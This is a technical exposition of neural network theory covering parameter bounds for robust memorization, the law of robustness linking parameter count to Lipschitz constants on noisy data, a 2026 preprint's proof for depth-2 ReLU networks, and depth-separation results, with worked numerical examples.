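When the robustness ratio ρ is above 1/(5√d), a projection onto log N dimensions could make balls with different labels overlap. A projection onto m dimensions keeps them disjoint as long as ρ ≤ (2/5)√(m/d), so m has to grow in proportion to ρ²d. Kim and colleagues choose m ≈ 9ρ²d, provided this exceeds a multiple of log N. The network then has to fit the projected examples with a robustness ratio of at most 5/6.

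For the projected data they use a network by Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), which robustly memorizes any N examples in m dimensions at any ratio below 1. Its width is of order m and its depth is Õ(N). Since a layer has about m² weights, the total is

Õ(N·m²) = Õ(N·d²·ρ⁴),

this time without errors. The logarithmic factor contains log(1/(1 − ρ)), so the number of parameters grows only slowly as ρ approaches 1, even though the Lipschitz constant has to grow like 1/(1 − ρ). Earlier work implied a bound of N·d³·ρ⁶ for ρ between 1/√d and 1/d^(1/6), which is larger by a factor of ρ²d.

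In two cases, the construction needs more parameters than the formula suggests. When ρ is at least 1/3, 9ρ²d is at least d, so a projection would not reduce the dimension. The proof then applies the network by Yu, Gao and Zhang in all d dimensions, which takes on the order of Nd² parameters, and the constant absorbs the factor ρ⁴. The projection also requires d to be at least 600·ln N, which is about 8,300 for a million examples. In lower dimensions the proof again uses the full network, and the logarithmic factors hide the extra parameters.

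Li and colleagues' upper bound of Õ(Nd) parameters for every ρ below 1/2 is not comparable with the figures of Kim and colleagues, although it looks much better. Li and colleagues count only non-zero weights, while Kim and colleagues also count the zeros. The network in Li and colleagues' bound has width Õ(Nd), so it can have only a few non-zero weights per neuron on average.

### How long the weights have to be

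The networks with few parameters need very precise weights. In the plain construction, a single weight holds the digits of a block of √N examples, so it needs Õ(√N) bits. The robust network for very small radii needs the same precision. For a million examples, this is on the order of 1,000 bits per weight, compared with 16 or 32 in common number formats. In the middle range, a weight needs about √g bits, which is of order 1/(d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2)).

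In both ranges, the number of parameters times the bits per parameter is about N, apart from logarithms and the first layer. Kim and colleagues show that these precisions are essentially the lowest possible for networks with so few parameters. This is because there are 2^N ways to put two labels on N points, and P weights of B bits each can take at most 2^(PB) combinations of values. A network of fixed architecture that can fit every labelling therefore needs PB ≥ N. With 32-bit weights, fitting every labelling of a million examples takes at least 31,250 parameters, far more than √N = 1,000.

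Above 1/(5√d), the construction uses up to Õ(N) bits per weight, and there is no matching proof that it has to.

### A million examples in 1,000 dimensions

Take N = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, and ignore constants and logarithmic factors. Plain memorization then costs √N + d = 2,000 parameters. For robust memorization, the bounds by Kim and colleagues give:

| ρ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
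| 10⁻⁹ | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 180,000 with small errors, 1,000,000 without |
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 10⁸ |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 10¹² |

At ρ = 0.5, almost all of the lower bound comes from the first layer, which needs 250 neurons with 1,000 weights each. The VC term adds about 1,200 parameters. The upper bound is 10⁶ · 10⁶ · 0.0625 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ parameters. Robust memorization at half the largest conceivable radius therefore takes at least 125 times as many parameters as plain memorization, and perhaps 30 million times as many. Because ρ is above 1/3, the proof builds an even larger network, with on the order of Nd² = 10¹² parameters.

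These figures are for the worst dataset of this size. For random points on a sphere, the depth-2 network with one neuron per example reaches a ratio of roughly 0.3 with about 10⁹ parameters, compared with the general upper bound of 8 × 10⁹.

The upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters match only for ratios ρ up to 1/(5N√d). Above that, the lower bound at first stays near √N + d, while the upper bound rises to N. For larger ratios and N above d, the bounds differ by a factor of about ρ²N wherever the width term dominates. At ρ = 0.5 and N = 1,000,000, that factor is about 250,000.

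Width explains little of this gap. When N exceeds d, the constructed networks have width Õ(ρ²d), and the lower bound on the first layer's width is ρ²d. But the construction stacks about N layers of this width, while the width term counts only the first. Plain memorization can use about √N layers because it encodes many examples in each weight, but no one has found a way to do the same with whole balls at larger radii. No one has proved that the later layers must be as wide as the first, either. Kim and colleagues, who published their bounds in October 2025, left the exact number of parameters open for all ratios above 1/(5N√d).

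## The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of networks that fit noisy labels

The bounds on robust memorization concern the worst dataset of a given size and measure robustness by the radius around the training examples. Another group of theorems concerns random data and measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant. These theorems imply that a network with few parameters must have a large Lipschitz constant if it fits noisy labels.

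### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck and colleagues stated the first version in 2020 as a conjecture. Draw N inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions and label each one +1 or −1 by a coin toss. They conjectured that, with high probability, every depth-2 network of width k that fits these labels has

Lip(f) ≥ c√(N/k)

on the sphere, for some constant c > 0. The conjecture covers weights of any size and every Lipschitz activation, including the ReLU.

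Fitting N random labels takes about N/d neurons, and at that width the conjectured lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is √d. The bound falls to a constant only when the number of neurons, k, is of order N, which is d times as many. The network with one neuron per example shows that order N neurons are also enough to achieve this. A companion conjecture is that at every width in between, some network has a Lipschitz constant of √(N/k), up to a constant factor. At those widths, the construction that uses one neuron for each group of examples achieves only N log(d)/k.

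Bubeck and colleagues proved the lower bound in several special cases. The proof for N close to d is short. A depth-2 network of width k depends on its input only through the k numbers wⱼ·x, so only the input's component in a certain k-dimensional subspace affects the output. The proof pairs each positive example with a negative one about √2 away. Once N is at least d, the differences between paired examples point in all directions about equally, so no k-dimensional subspace contains more than a share of order k/d of their total squared length. For at least one pair, the output therefore has to change by 2 over a distance of order √(k/d), which gives a slope of order √(d/k). This matches the conjecture when N and d are of the same order but is weaker for larger N. With N = 1,000,000 and d = k = 1,000, it gives a slope of order 1, while the conjecture gives about 32.

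For polynomial activations of degree p, the Lipschitz constant is provably at least of order √(N/d^(p−1)) at any width k, which matches the conjectured √(N/k) when k is of order d^(p−1). For the quadratic activation without biases, it is at least of order √(Nd)/k, which is larger than √(N/k) when k < d. The ReLU is not a polynomial, so neither result applies to it.

For general activations without biases, they proved a lower bound of √(N/k) on a quantity that is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant. For the ReLU, this quantity is the length of the output weight vector times the largest factor by which the first weight matrix stretches any vector. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, objects that this result is uninformative about the conjecture because the Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than this quantity.

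Their experiments agree with the conjecture. They trained depth-2 ReLU networks of width k on N = 10,000 random examples, with the dimension d ranging from 10 to 5,000, and recorded the steepest gradient at 1,000 random points. With k = N, the steepest gradient stayed roughly constant as d grew, and with k = 10N/d it grew in proportion to √d. However, random points can miss the steepest place, and training may not find the smoothest network of a given width.

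Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound of order √(N/k)/(AB) for depth-2 networks without biases. Here A limits the length of the output weight vector and B the length of each neuron's weight vector. Their proof uses the Rademacher complexity, which is the correlation with random signs that the best network in the class achieves on average. For these networks it is at most of order AB√(k/N). They treat A and B as constants and conclude that the conjecture holds for bounded weights.

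However, a network that fits random labels has a correlation of order 1 with random signs, so it can fit them only if AB is at least of order √(N/k). The bound therefore never exceeds a constant for networks that fit, so it does not rule out small, smooth ones. The same problem affects their result for deeper networks, from which they conclude that a constant slope requires order log N layers. But under their limits on the weights, fitting the labels at all requires that many layers.

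A preprint by Shmalo from July 2026 claims the conjecture for ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor.

### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke replaced the depth-2 network with any class of functions that has P adjustable parameters. Their theorem has these hypotheses:

- The examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) are independent draws from one distribution, with labels between −1 and 1.
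- The labels are noisy. The noise level ν is the variance that remains in y once x is known, averaged over x, and it must be positive. For coin-toss labels, ν = 1. If somebody flips correct ±1 labels with probability q, then ν = 4q(1 − q).
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. This holds for the uniform distribution on the unit sphere and for Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate. The inputs may also come from a mixture of m such distributions if m log m is small compared with Nε², where ε is the margin defined below.
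- The parameters lie in a region of diameter W, and moving them a distance t changes the output by at most Jt at any input. W and J enter the bound only through their logarithm. This is why parameters of polynomial size in N and d cost only a logarithmic factor.
- The function fits the data below the noise level, so its mean squared error on the training examples is at most ν − ε for some ε > 0.
- The dimension d is at least of order L²ν/ε². Without this condition the bound is weaker by a factor of √ν.

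Then, with high probability, every function in the class that fits the data this well satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ C·(ε/√ν)·√(Nd/P),

where C contains a constant and the logarithmic factor. For coin-toss labels and an exact fit, ε/√ν is 1. A depth-2 network has about kd parameters, so √(Nd/P) is about √(N/k). The theorem therefore proves the conjecture for weights of polynomial size, up to logarithms.

For networks of depth D, the constant J can grow like a D-th power of the weights, so its logarithm adds a factor of D, and the bound becomes √(Nd/(DP)). Taken literally, this allows deep networks a smaller Lipschitz constant than wide ones with the same P. But the factor of D almost disappears if the product of the layers' stretching factors grows only polynomially, and Bubeck and Sellke knew of no network that uses depth to achieve the smaller constant.

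The lower bound requires some limit on the size of the parameters. Without a limit, a single real parameter could index a list of functions that contains an approximation to every Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Even a three-layer network gives a counterexample if its weights can be arbitrarily large.

Pruning a large network does not avoid the bound. If only s of the P parameters are non-zero, s log P replaces P in the bound, so the original size helps only logarithmically. For the same reason, Bubeck and Sellke rule out avoiding the bound by distillation, which trains a small network on the outputs of a large trained one.

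### Why a smooth function cannot fit noise

Suppose a network exactly fits labels chosen by coin toss. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant at random inputs. For example, the first coordinate x₁ has Lipschitz constant 1 and ranges from −1 to 1 on the unit sphere, but at a random point in 1,000 dimensions its absolute value is typically about 0.03. In general, if f has Lipschitz constant L on the unit sphere in d dimensions, its value at a random point is usually within a few multiples of L/√d of its mean.

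Fix a function f before drawing the data, and suppose that its mean is at most 0. (If it is positive, the same argument works with the labels −1.) An output of +1 is then at least 1 away from the mean, and the probability of this at a random input is at most 2exp(−d/(2cL²)). About N/2 examples have the label +1, and f has to deviate this far at every one of them. The probability that f fits the data is therefore at most about

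exp(−Nd/(4cL²)),

as long as L² is well below d.

The class contains infinitely many functions, but we can round the parameters so finely that the outputs barely change. If each parameter then has e^ℓ possible values, there are e^(Pℓ) networks to consider. The probability that any of those with Lipschitz constant at most L fits the data is at most

e^(Pℓ) · exp(−Nd/(4cL²)).

This is tiny if Nd/(4cL²) is clearly larger than Pℓ, so a network that fits the noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about ½√(Nd/(cPℓ)).

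For an approximate fit, the proof uses a different random quantity, the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ, where zᵢ is the noise in label i, or yᵢ minus the mean of y at that input. The noise contributes about ν to the mean squared error of any function chosen independently of it. For the error to fall to ν − ε, the outputs must correlate with the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke show that the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ must be at least ε/4. The mean of f contributes almost nothing to this average, because the noise averages out. The rest of f is of size L/√d, so its contribution is typically of order L/√(Nd). The probability that this contribution reaches ε/8 is at most 2exp(−ε²Nd/(10⁴cL²)), and the counting of networks proceeds as before.

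The argument also explains why mixtures are allowed. If the inputs form clusters, a smooth function can take a different value on each cluster, which is enough to separate the classes. But it is nearly constant within each cluster, so it cannot fit the noise there, provided there are many more examples than clusters.

### A million examples in 1,000 dimensions

With N = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, the product Nd is one billion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for coin-toss labels is:

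| Parameters P | Parameters per example | Lower bound on Lip(f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

A million parameters thus force a constant of about 32, and only a billion bring the bound down to order 1.

The omitted factors are large. If ℓ is 20, the argument for exact fits gives a lower bound of 3.5 instead of 32 (with c = 1). *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version for approximate fits with explicit but unoptimized constants, including a factor of 1/512. With ℓ = 20 and a million parameters, its lower bound is 0.014, far below 1.4, the smallest Lipschitz constant that lets a function change from −1 to +1 between two inputs √2 apart. At this size, the law is much more informative about how the Lipschitz constant scales than about its value.

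The scaling is the best possible for general classes of functions. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump of height yᵢ around each input. Random inputs are at least 1 apart, so the bumps can be wide and the slope is of order 1. Storing the inputs and labels takes N(d + 1) parameters. To use fewer, they first project the inputs onto P/N dimensions. This shrinks the distances by a factor of about √(P/(Nd)), so the bumps must be narrower and the slope rises to order √(Nd/P). With 100 million parameters, for example, the projection has 100 dimensions and the slope is about 3.2. The method works if P/N is at least of order log N.

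These bumps are not ReLU networks. The depth-2 ReLU interpolant of width 2N has a Lipschitz constant of O(1) and about 2Nd parameters, but no one has shown that narrower depth-2 ReLU networks can reach √(N/k).

### What the law suggests about image datasets

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who in 2018 trained networks of various sizes to resist attacks on MNIST. Accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, Nd is between about 1 and 10 million. This range is closer to the observed sizes than the count given by the old rule of one parameter per example.

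ImageNet has 14 million images, each made up of about 200,000 numbers. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the effective dimension of these images was a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, and estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were training robustly in 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

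They call this discussion highly speculative, and its weakest point is the effective dimension. One study they cite estimates it at about 40 for ImageNet, which makes Nd only 560 million, within the size range of networks that already existed. The spread of the data also matters, because a sphere of radius r below 1 behaves as if it had dimension d/r².

The noise level is also unclear. They tentatively take it to be the ordinary test error of good models, a few percent for MNIST. Finally, the experiments measured robust test error under ℓ∞ perturbations, whereas the law concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

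### Other inputs, losses and outputs

The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution on the unit ball. A function with Lipschitz constant L still varies by at most 2L there, but it need not be within L/√d of its mean. The same proof then gives a lower bound of only √(N/P), which falls to order 1 at N parameters instead of Nd.

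They present this as a proof of the two-layer conjecture, but they take k to be the number of parameters. In the conjecture, k is the number of neurons. A two-layer network with k neurons has P ≈ kd parameters, so their bound is √(N/(kd)). At k = N/d this is a constant, while the conjecture gives √d.

As evidence that N parameters may be enough, Wu and colleagues point out that a network with a million parameters, or 20 per image, can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. This example does not distinguish between the two laws, because it is also consistent with the universal law if the images have an effective dimension of about 20.

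A lower bound of order N^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant also holds for any function that fits the noisy labels, however many parameters it has. N points in a d-dimensional ball cannot all be much farther than N^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbours, and label noise gives some of these nearby points different labels, so the function must change quickly between them. For a million examples, N^(1/d) is 10 in six dimensions but only 1.01 in 1,000, so this bound matters only when N is exponentially large in d.

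Peter considers inputs between these extremes, whose deviations from the mean have exponential instead of Gaussian tails. The rate √(Nd/P) still holds, but only if P times its logarithmic factor is at most 61N. The theorem shows that networks with about one parameter per example are steep, but it does not cover the range from there up to Nd parameters, the size at which the law predicts that they become smooth. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. For similar inputs, Bubeck and Sellke mention a weaker bound of order N√d/P, which in the example falls to 1 at about 32 million parameters instead of a billion.

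Peter also extends the law to several outputs and to inputs that form a Markov chain, where each input depends on the one before. The rate for the chain is the same, but more examples are needed. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work by Das and colleagues that extends the law beyond squared error to a broad family of losses, including common ones for classification.

### Noise, steepness and size

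The law fails without label noise. If the label is the first coordinate of x, for example, the function f(x) = x₁ fits any number of examples with Lipschitz constant 1 and only d parameters. Real datasets do contain wrong labels, about 3.3% on average in the most-cited ones, according to a study that Wu and colleagues quote. But a network does not have to fit them. Bubeck and Sellke note that training could stop once the error reaches the noise level, in which case the law no longer implies that the network must be large. They cite 2020 experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which stopping early improved robustness.

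Dohmatob raises the more basic objection that a network can be steep and still robust, as in the one-dimensional example with slope 100. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that the law depends on using the worst-case slope, since some functions fit the data even though their average squared gradient is exponentially small.

Dohmatob therefore studies the root mean square of the gradient over the sphere. For linear models whose training error on noisy labels is below the noise level, this quantity is at least of order √N times the gap between the two. It is also of order √N for networks with random, fixed hidden weights and trained output weights, when d and k are of similar size. These models are close to linear regression, so they are less able to be steep only in a small region. The results do not carry over to ReLU networks in general.

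*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead of the slope. According to Peter's summary, if a classifier fits N examples in d dimensions and comes from a class of about e^P classifiers, where P is at least N, this distance is at most of order P/(N√d). With one parameter per example in 1,000 dimensions, the average distance is at most about 0.03, up to constants. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this average is not sensitive to a steep region near only a few inputs.

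The law also does not guarantee that a large network is smooth, because multiplying the weights of any network by a large number makes it steeper without changing P. Training may also fail to find the smooth solutions. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that models with random, fixed hidden weights remain non-robust at every size, by a measure of sensitivity suited to those models.

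### Why small networks can still memorize robustly

Kim and colleagues achieve robust memorization with about √N + d parameters for very small radii, which seems to conflict with a law that requires Nd. In the example, these counts are 2,000 and a billion.

The figure of Nd belongs to a constant slope, and small radii do not require one. Random inputs on the unit sphere are about √2 apart. A network that outputs the exact labels and has Lipschitz constant L is certain to have a robustness ratio ρ of at least √2/L. To guarantee a given ρ in this way, L can be as large as √2/ρ, and the law then asks for only Ndρ²/2 parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the figures for the example are:

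| ρ | Parameters the law requires for a Lipschitz guarantee | Upper bound for robust memorization of any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | less than 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 5,000,000 | 10⁸ |
| 0.5 | 125,000,000 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |

In every row, the known robust networks have more parameters than the law requires, so they do not even come close to violating it.

A smaller robust network would also be consistent with the law. At ρ = 0.5, the lower bound of Kim and colleagues is 250,000 parameters. If a robust network of that size existed for random data, its Lipschitz constant would have to be at least about 63 under the law, and the network could change that steeply in the gaps between the balls.

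The smallest memorizing networks also fall outside the theorem's hypotheses, because their weights have about √N binary digits and so are far from polynomial in size. The size of the weights and the depth of about √N together multiply P in the full formula by roughly N. For the network with 2,000 parameters, the bound drops from about 700 to below 1.

Bubeck and Sellke describe the 2019 result by Gao and colleagues, which underlies the √(Nd) bound on robust memorization, as a restricted version of their own law for constant slopes. But the quantity of order Nd in that result is the VC dimension, which for ReLU networks implies only about √(Nd) parameters, or 32,000 in the example.

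## What a further layer changes

Bubeck and Sellke proved the law of robustness only for weights of limited size, although the original conjecture, which concerns networks with one hidden layer, allows any weights. Huge weights let a network with two hidden layers violate the law, at least with a specially designed activation. A recent preprint claims that they do not let a ReLU network with one hidden layer do so. Depth may also matter when the weights are of ordinary size, because some functions need far fewer neurons to approximate with two hidden layers than with one.

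### A three-layer network below the bound

In an appendix to their paper, Bubeck and Sellke construct a depth-3 network whose Lipschitz constant is much smaller than the law's lower bound for its parameter count. The network fits labels chosen by coin toss on up to 2^d/100 random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions.

The construction divides the sphere into 2^d cells, one for each pattern of coordinate signs, so there are at least a hundred times as many cells as examples. It excludes thin strips where some coordinate is within 1/(100d^(3/2)) of zero, which cover at most a tenth of the sphere. With high probability, at least three quarters of the examples lie outside the strips and share a cell with no other example.

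There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells with +1 and −1. For each labeling, some function with slope at most 100d^(3/2) matches the labels at every point outside the strips. This slope is enough because two such points in different cells differ by at least 1/(50d^(3/2)) in some coordinate, and their labels differ by at most 2. One of these functions gives the correct label to every example that has a cell to itself.

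The network's fixed weights encode the list of functions, and a single adjustable parameter a selects among them. If a is the whole number ℓ, the output is function number ℓ. If a lies between two whole numbers, the output is a weighted average of the two neighbouring functions.

In 100 dimensions, N can be about 10²⁸. With one parameter, the law would require a slope of about 10¹⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the network's slope is at most of order 100,000. The fit is good enough for the law to apply, because halving the network's output gives a mean squared error of at most 3/4, below the noise level of 1, even if the network gets a quarter of the examples completely wrong.

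Counting only one parameter is generous, since the network has a separate branch for each of the 2^(2^d) labellings. But the number of neurons in each branch is only polynomial in d, and the branches differ only in their biases, so we could keep one branch and adjust its biases instead. Under the law, the slope would still have to grow exponentially with d.

The example is consistent with the theorem for bounded weights. The parameter a ranges up to 2^(2^d), so it has about 2^d binary digits. The theorem's lower bound depends on the logarithm of that range, which cancels the factor N and leaves a bound of order √d at most. Bubeck and Sellke note that a shorter list of about N·2^N random labellings also works. The parameter then has little more than one binary digit per example and essentially records the labels.

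This network does not use the ReLU activation. Its construction relies on the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, by which any continuous function of several variables can be built using only sums and functions of one variable. Bubeck and Sellke put all the one-variable functions they need side by side in a single activation, and each neuron's bias determines which part of it the neuron uses. They cannot describe this activation explicitly, and they leave open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

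A ReLU version could not be this extreme, because the VC dimension's lower bound of order √N parameters holds for weights of any size.

### Two layers with weights of any size

Shmalo claims the law for depth-2 ReLU networks without any limit on the weights. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in at least three dimensions, or Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate. If the mean squared error of a network of width k is at least ε below the noise level, then with high probability

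Lip(f) ≥ cε·√(N / ((k + 1)·log(C(k + 1)Nd/ε))),

where c and C are constants. The Lipschitz constant is measured on the sphere, or on the ball of radius 2 for Gaussian inputs. Apart from the logarithm, this is the conjecture by Bubeck and colleagues. With N = 1,000,000 and d = k = 1,000, the logarithm reduces the conjectured bound from about 32 to about 6, again ignoring constants.

The proof of the universal law counts rounded parameters, which is impossible if the weights are unbounded. Shmalo instead rewrites each network so that its Lipschitz constant limits its coefficients, and then counts functions.

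The rewriting first scales each neuron to the form ασ(u·x − t), where u has length 1. Along the flat boundary u·x = t, the neuron bends the function, and this boundary is its kink. Neurons with the same kink can be merged. For example, 1,000,001·σ(u·x − t) − 1,000,000·σ(u·x − t) is simply σ(u·x − t). If two neurons share a kink but face in opposite directions, the identity σ(−z) = σ(z) − z turns one of them around and leaves a linear term. Neurons whose kinks miss the domain are linear or zero there. The result is

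f(x) = v·x + c₀ + α₁σ(u₁·x − t₁) + … + αₘσ(uₘ·x − tₘ),

with m ≤ k and no two kinks the same.

The central lemma, which Shmalo calls rigidity, is that if f has Lipschitz constant L on a ball, then |αⱼ| ≤ 2L for every j. The proof starts with the part of kink j inside the ball, a disc of dimension d − 1. Any other kink is parallel to it or crosses it in a set of dimension at most d − 2. Finitely many such sets cannot cover the disc, so some point x* of the disc lies on no other kink. Near x*, all the other neurons are linear or zero, so f is a linear function plus αⱼσ(uⱼ·x − tⱼ).

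Along the line through x* in the direction uⱼ, f has slope β before the kink and β + αⱼ after it. Both slopes lie between −L and L, so |αⱼ| ≤ 2L.

Large coefficients can therefore cancel only if they belong to the same kink, and then the rewriting has already merged them. If two kinks differ slightly and have coefficients of 10,000 and −10,000, f has a slope of about 10,000 in the narrow gap between them. Shmalo tested both cases numerically by inserting such pairs in random networks, and the bound held in all 27 trials.

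On the sphere, the lemma gives |αⱼ|·√(1 − tⱼ²) ≤ 2L. The extra factor appears because a path along the sphere crosses the kink at an angle. A neuron that is active only on a tiny cap can therefore have a large coefficient, but its output is at most 2L√(1 − tⱼ), so the proof can delete the neurons with the smallest caps with little error.

A similar argument bounds the linear term v. On a ball, the slope of f at a point off all the kinks is v plus the sum of αⱼuⱼ over the active neurons. The slope has length at most L and the sum has length at most 2Lk, so v has length at most L(1 + 2k).

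All functions with Lipschitz constant at most L can thus be written with parameters from a bounded set, however large the original weights were. Rounding these parameters gives about e^(kdℓ) functions, where ℓ is a logarithmic factor. The rest of the proof follows that of the universal law, with kd in place of P.

The bound depends only on the rewritten function, so it still holds with the number of distinct kinks in place of the number of neurons. A network with a million neurons but only 1,000 distinct kinks is subject to the bound for 1,000 neurons, so redundant neurons do not make a smooth fit easier.

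It is not known whether the logarithm is necessary. If N is at least of order kd² log(kd), Shmalo removes N from the logarithm, which leaves log(Ckd) for coin-toss labels. For widths slightly below N, Shmalo also shows that the version without any logarithm would follow from a single inequality, which has not been proved.

Shmalo also trained networks on 192 random examples in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that pushes the slope down. At widths of 24, 96 and 384, the largest slopes found were 5.5, 4.9 and 4.8, while the values of √(N/k) are 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. These results agree with the lower bound. They do not suggest that narrow networks can achieve it, but they do not rule it out either, because the networks were not trained to the smallest possible slope.

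The theorem needs independent checking. The paper is a preprint by one author, dated 7 July 2026, and a search found no published version or check of the proof. Peter cites the theorem as proved but does not use it. The proof of the rigidity lemma on a ball is short enough for readers to verify. The argument that counts functions on the sphere is longer because it has to handle caps of many sizes.

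### Circles, smooth activations and deeper networks

The proof of rigidity needs a point that lies on one kink and no other. On a circle, a kink consists of only two points, and each can also lie on another kink. Shmalo uses this to build a counterexample from four neurons and four angles A < B < C < D, with A close to B and C close to D. The neurons are active on the arcs AD, BD, BC and AC, and their coefficients alternate in sign in that order. Each angle is an endpoint of two arcs whose coefficients have opposite signs, and the coefficients can be chosen so that the two jumps in slope there cancel exactly. As A approaches B and C approaches D, the slope of the whole function approaches zero, but the coefficients do not.

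Smooth activations have no kinks at all. If s is a smooth activation, the two-neuron network

(s(u·x + h) − s(u·x))/h

has output weights of size 1/h. As h shrinks, the weights grow without limit, but the function approaches the derivative of s at u·x, which can have a moderate slope. The Lipschitz constant therefore does not limit the weights, and the counting argument does not apply.

For general Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proves the conjecture only for very narrow networks. A network of width 1 with a linear term depends on its input through two numbers. When N points are reduced to two numbers each, some pairs with opposite labels are only about 1/√N apart, so an exact fit needs a slope of order √N. If N is at least of order d log(Nd), sharper versions of this argument cover width 2, and also width 3 when d is at least of order log(Nd).

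In a deeper ReLU network, the kinks of the second hidden layer bend where they cross those of the first, and the jump in slope across a kink changes from one region to the next. A first-layer neuron's kink can disappear where all the second-layer neurons it feeds into are inactive. A single point therefore no longer determines a coefficient, so Shmalo's proof does not work at depth 3, though the law may still hold there.

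Shmalo calls depth 2 the critical depth, since limits on the weights are unnecessary there but necessary at depth 3. However, the depth-2 theorem covers piecewise-linear activations, while the depth-3 counterexample uses a special activation from Bubeck and Sellke. It is still open whether a depth-3 ReLU network with huge weights can violate the law of robustness.

### Functions that need a second hidden layer

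A depth separation is a proof that a small network of one depth can approximate some function, while a shallower network must be much larger to do so. The best-known examples use functions that oscillate rapidly.

Matus Telgarsky's 2016 result for very deep networks uses repeated triangle functions, which also appear in the networks that memorize with about √N parameters. Applying the triangle function L times takes on the order of L layers and produces 2^(L−1) triangles on the unit interval. A depth-2 network with k neurons has at most k kinks along a line, so it needs about 2^L neurons to reproduce these triangles. But their slope is also 2^L. If the peaks belong to one class and the valleys to the other, opposite examples are only 2^(−L) apart, so any robustness radius must be very small.

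To compare depth 2 with depth 3, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir (2016) used a radial function, which depends only on the distance of x from the origin. Depth 3 suits such functions because the first hidden layer can approximate the square of each coordinate, the squares sum to ‖x‖², and the second hidden layer can apply a function of this number. Depth 2 is less suited to them because each hidden neuron varies in only one direction, while a radial function varies in all directions.

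Eldan and Shamir's function takes the values +1 and −1 on order d² thin rings at distances of order √d from the origin. They proved that depth-2 networks need width exponential in d to approximate it, however large their weights are. Amit Daniely gave a simpler proof in 2017 for networks whose weights are limited in size. His function can be reduced to sin(2πd³‖x‖²), whose slope in the unit ball reaches 4πd³, or more than 12 million in 100 dimensions.

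Dividing such a function by its slope makes it less steep but shrinks its oscillations by the same factor. In 100 dimensions, dividing by 2πd³ reduces their height to less than a millionth. The approximation must be accurate enough to reproduce them, so it is unclear whether the number of dimensions or the required accuracy makes the function hard to approximate.

### Radial functions with constant slope

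Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, separated the two effects. They considered radial functions with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit ball and required the error to be at most η at every point. A depth-2 ReLU network of width

exp(O(η⁻⁹ log(d/η)))

is then enough. For a fixed accuracy η, this is polynomial in d, so the exponential advantage of depth 3 disappears.

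The proof starts with exponential neurons whose weight vectors w point in random directions. By symmetry, the average of exp(w·x) over all directions of w depends only on the length of x. The average over a random sample of directions is close to this one, so a single hidden layer can approximate a radial function. ReLU neurons can approximate the exponential along each direction. The proof then combines scaled copies of this radial function to approximate the even powers ‖x‖², ‖x‖⁴ and so on, and combinations of these powers approximate any continuous function of the length. The whole construction needs only one hidden layer, because a sum of depth-2 networks is a depth-2 network.

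A second theorem gives a width of exp(O(d log(1/η))), which is polynomial in 1/η for a fixed dimension d. But no bound can be polynomial in both d and 1/η. Safran and colleagues derive this from the earlier results, using two functions that a depth-2 network can approximate only with width exponential in d. The first is the sine function divided by 2πd³, for an accuracy of order 1/d³. The second is a single cone, max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), for an accuracy of order 1/d⁶, with the error averaged over a suitable distribution of inputs.

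These lower bounds rely on the same assumptions as the earlier proofs. The result for the sine function limits the weights to exponential size, and the one for the cone uses inputs from an unbounded region. In 2019, Safran and colleagues described proving a depth separation without either assumption as a major open problem.

### Robust classifiers at depth 2

Robustness alone does not require a second hidden layer, because a wide enough depth-2 network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The distance function for separated data has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1 − ρ throughout the balls of radius r around the examples. Any network that approximates it with an error below 1 − ρ is therefore correct on all the balls. How wide such a network must be remains open.

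Consider one positive example x₊ in the unit ball, surrounded by any number of negative examples at a distance of at least δ. The radial function

f(x) = 1 − 2‖x − x₊‖/δ

is at least 1 − ρ on the positive ball and at most −(1 − ρ) on all the negative ones. It might seem that a depth-2 network would need exponentially many neurons to enclose the positive ball, since a polytope generally needs exponentially many faces to approximate a sphere closely. But f has slope 2/δ, so the theorem by Safran and colleagues gives a depth-2 network whose width is polynomial in d for fixed δ and ρ, however many negative examples there are.

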